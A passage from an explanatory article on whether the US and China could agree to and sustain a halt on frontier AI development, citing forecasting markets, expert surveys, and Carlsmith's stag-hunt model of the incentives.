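| US and China are both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (Metaculus) | 19% in 2030, 40% in 2040 | July 2025 |
| US and China sign such a treaty (Metaculus) | 35% by 2030, 70% by 2040 | December 2024 |
| An enforced international moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 (Manifold) | 23% | March 2026 |

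The 9 percent figure comes from 49 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, before the September summit. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* would both count a treaty that only monitored AI, which is much weaker than a halt. The gap between the two forecasts may partly reflect the date, but it is also consistent with the difference between signing a treaty and being bound by it.

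Manifold's question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* comes closest to describing a halt, but few people had traded on it. It would also count a moratorium by an American-led coalition without China, if the coalition promised to enforce it on others. Combining its 23 percent probability with the middle case gives about a 5 percent chance that a halt starts by the end of 2033 and lasts twenty-five years.

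### Why sceptics and defenders disagree

Sceptics think AI is too useful to give up for long. Beyond a certain size, a bigger nuclear bomb adds nothing, but no government can name the point at which smarter AI would stop being worth having. The danger is also hard to explain, and experts disagree about its size. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI advances rapidly, and a 1 percent chance if it advances slowly.

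The sceptics' other main reason for doubting that a halt would last is distrust between the United States and China. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. If Beijing signed a deal under that threat, it might abandon the deal once the threat ended.

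Defenders reply that no past treaty protected its members from extinction. When an American president left the ABM Treaty, he did not expect the missile interceptors it restricted to endanger his own life. ABC News reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10 percent. If leaders on both sides came to believe a similar estimate, they would want the halt for their own sake.

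Carlsmith makes this argument with a simple game. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If your rival does, it is 60 percent. If neither rushes, it is 10 percent, and the resulting world is somewhere between one your side leads and one your rival leads. You should rush if your rival does, but you may do better to hold back if your rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who will each wait for a stag only if they trust the others not to leave to chase a hare.

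Suppose a world your side leads is worth 1, a world your rival leads is worth v, and extinction is worth 0. If your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, if a shared world is worth the average of 1 and v, so it is better when v is above about 0.11. Only a government that thought living under its rival's leadership was nearly as bad as extinction would break the halt while the other side kept it. Some officials in both capitals may think that, and others may not believe in the risk of extinction at all.

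Carlsmith warns that predictions of failure can be self-fulfilling, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has strong reason to cheat first. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact would depend on inspection methods that do not yet exist. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say the science of verification is at an early stage. They also think China's rejection of a slowdown may not be permanent, because Chinese companies could see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

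Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades. If algorithms kept improving at roughly the pace the MIRI drafters assume, a secret project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but he thinks better algorithms could still make a halt of decades unworkable. He is more hopeful about a halt of a few years, and he thinks those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

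He also describes the drawbacks of restraint. Governments would need intrusive surveillance to be confident that nobody was doing secret research, and whoever ran it would gain dangerous power. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He still supports attempting restraint, but disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to give up on alignment and campaign only for a ban. A pause of a few years would help much less if nobody used it to learn how to make AI safe.
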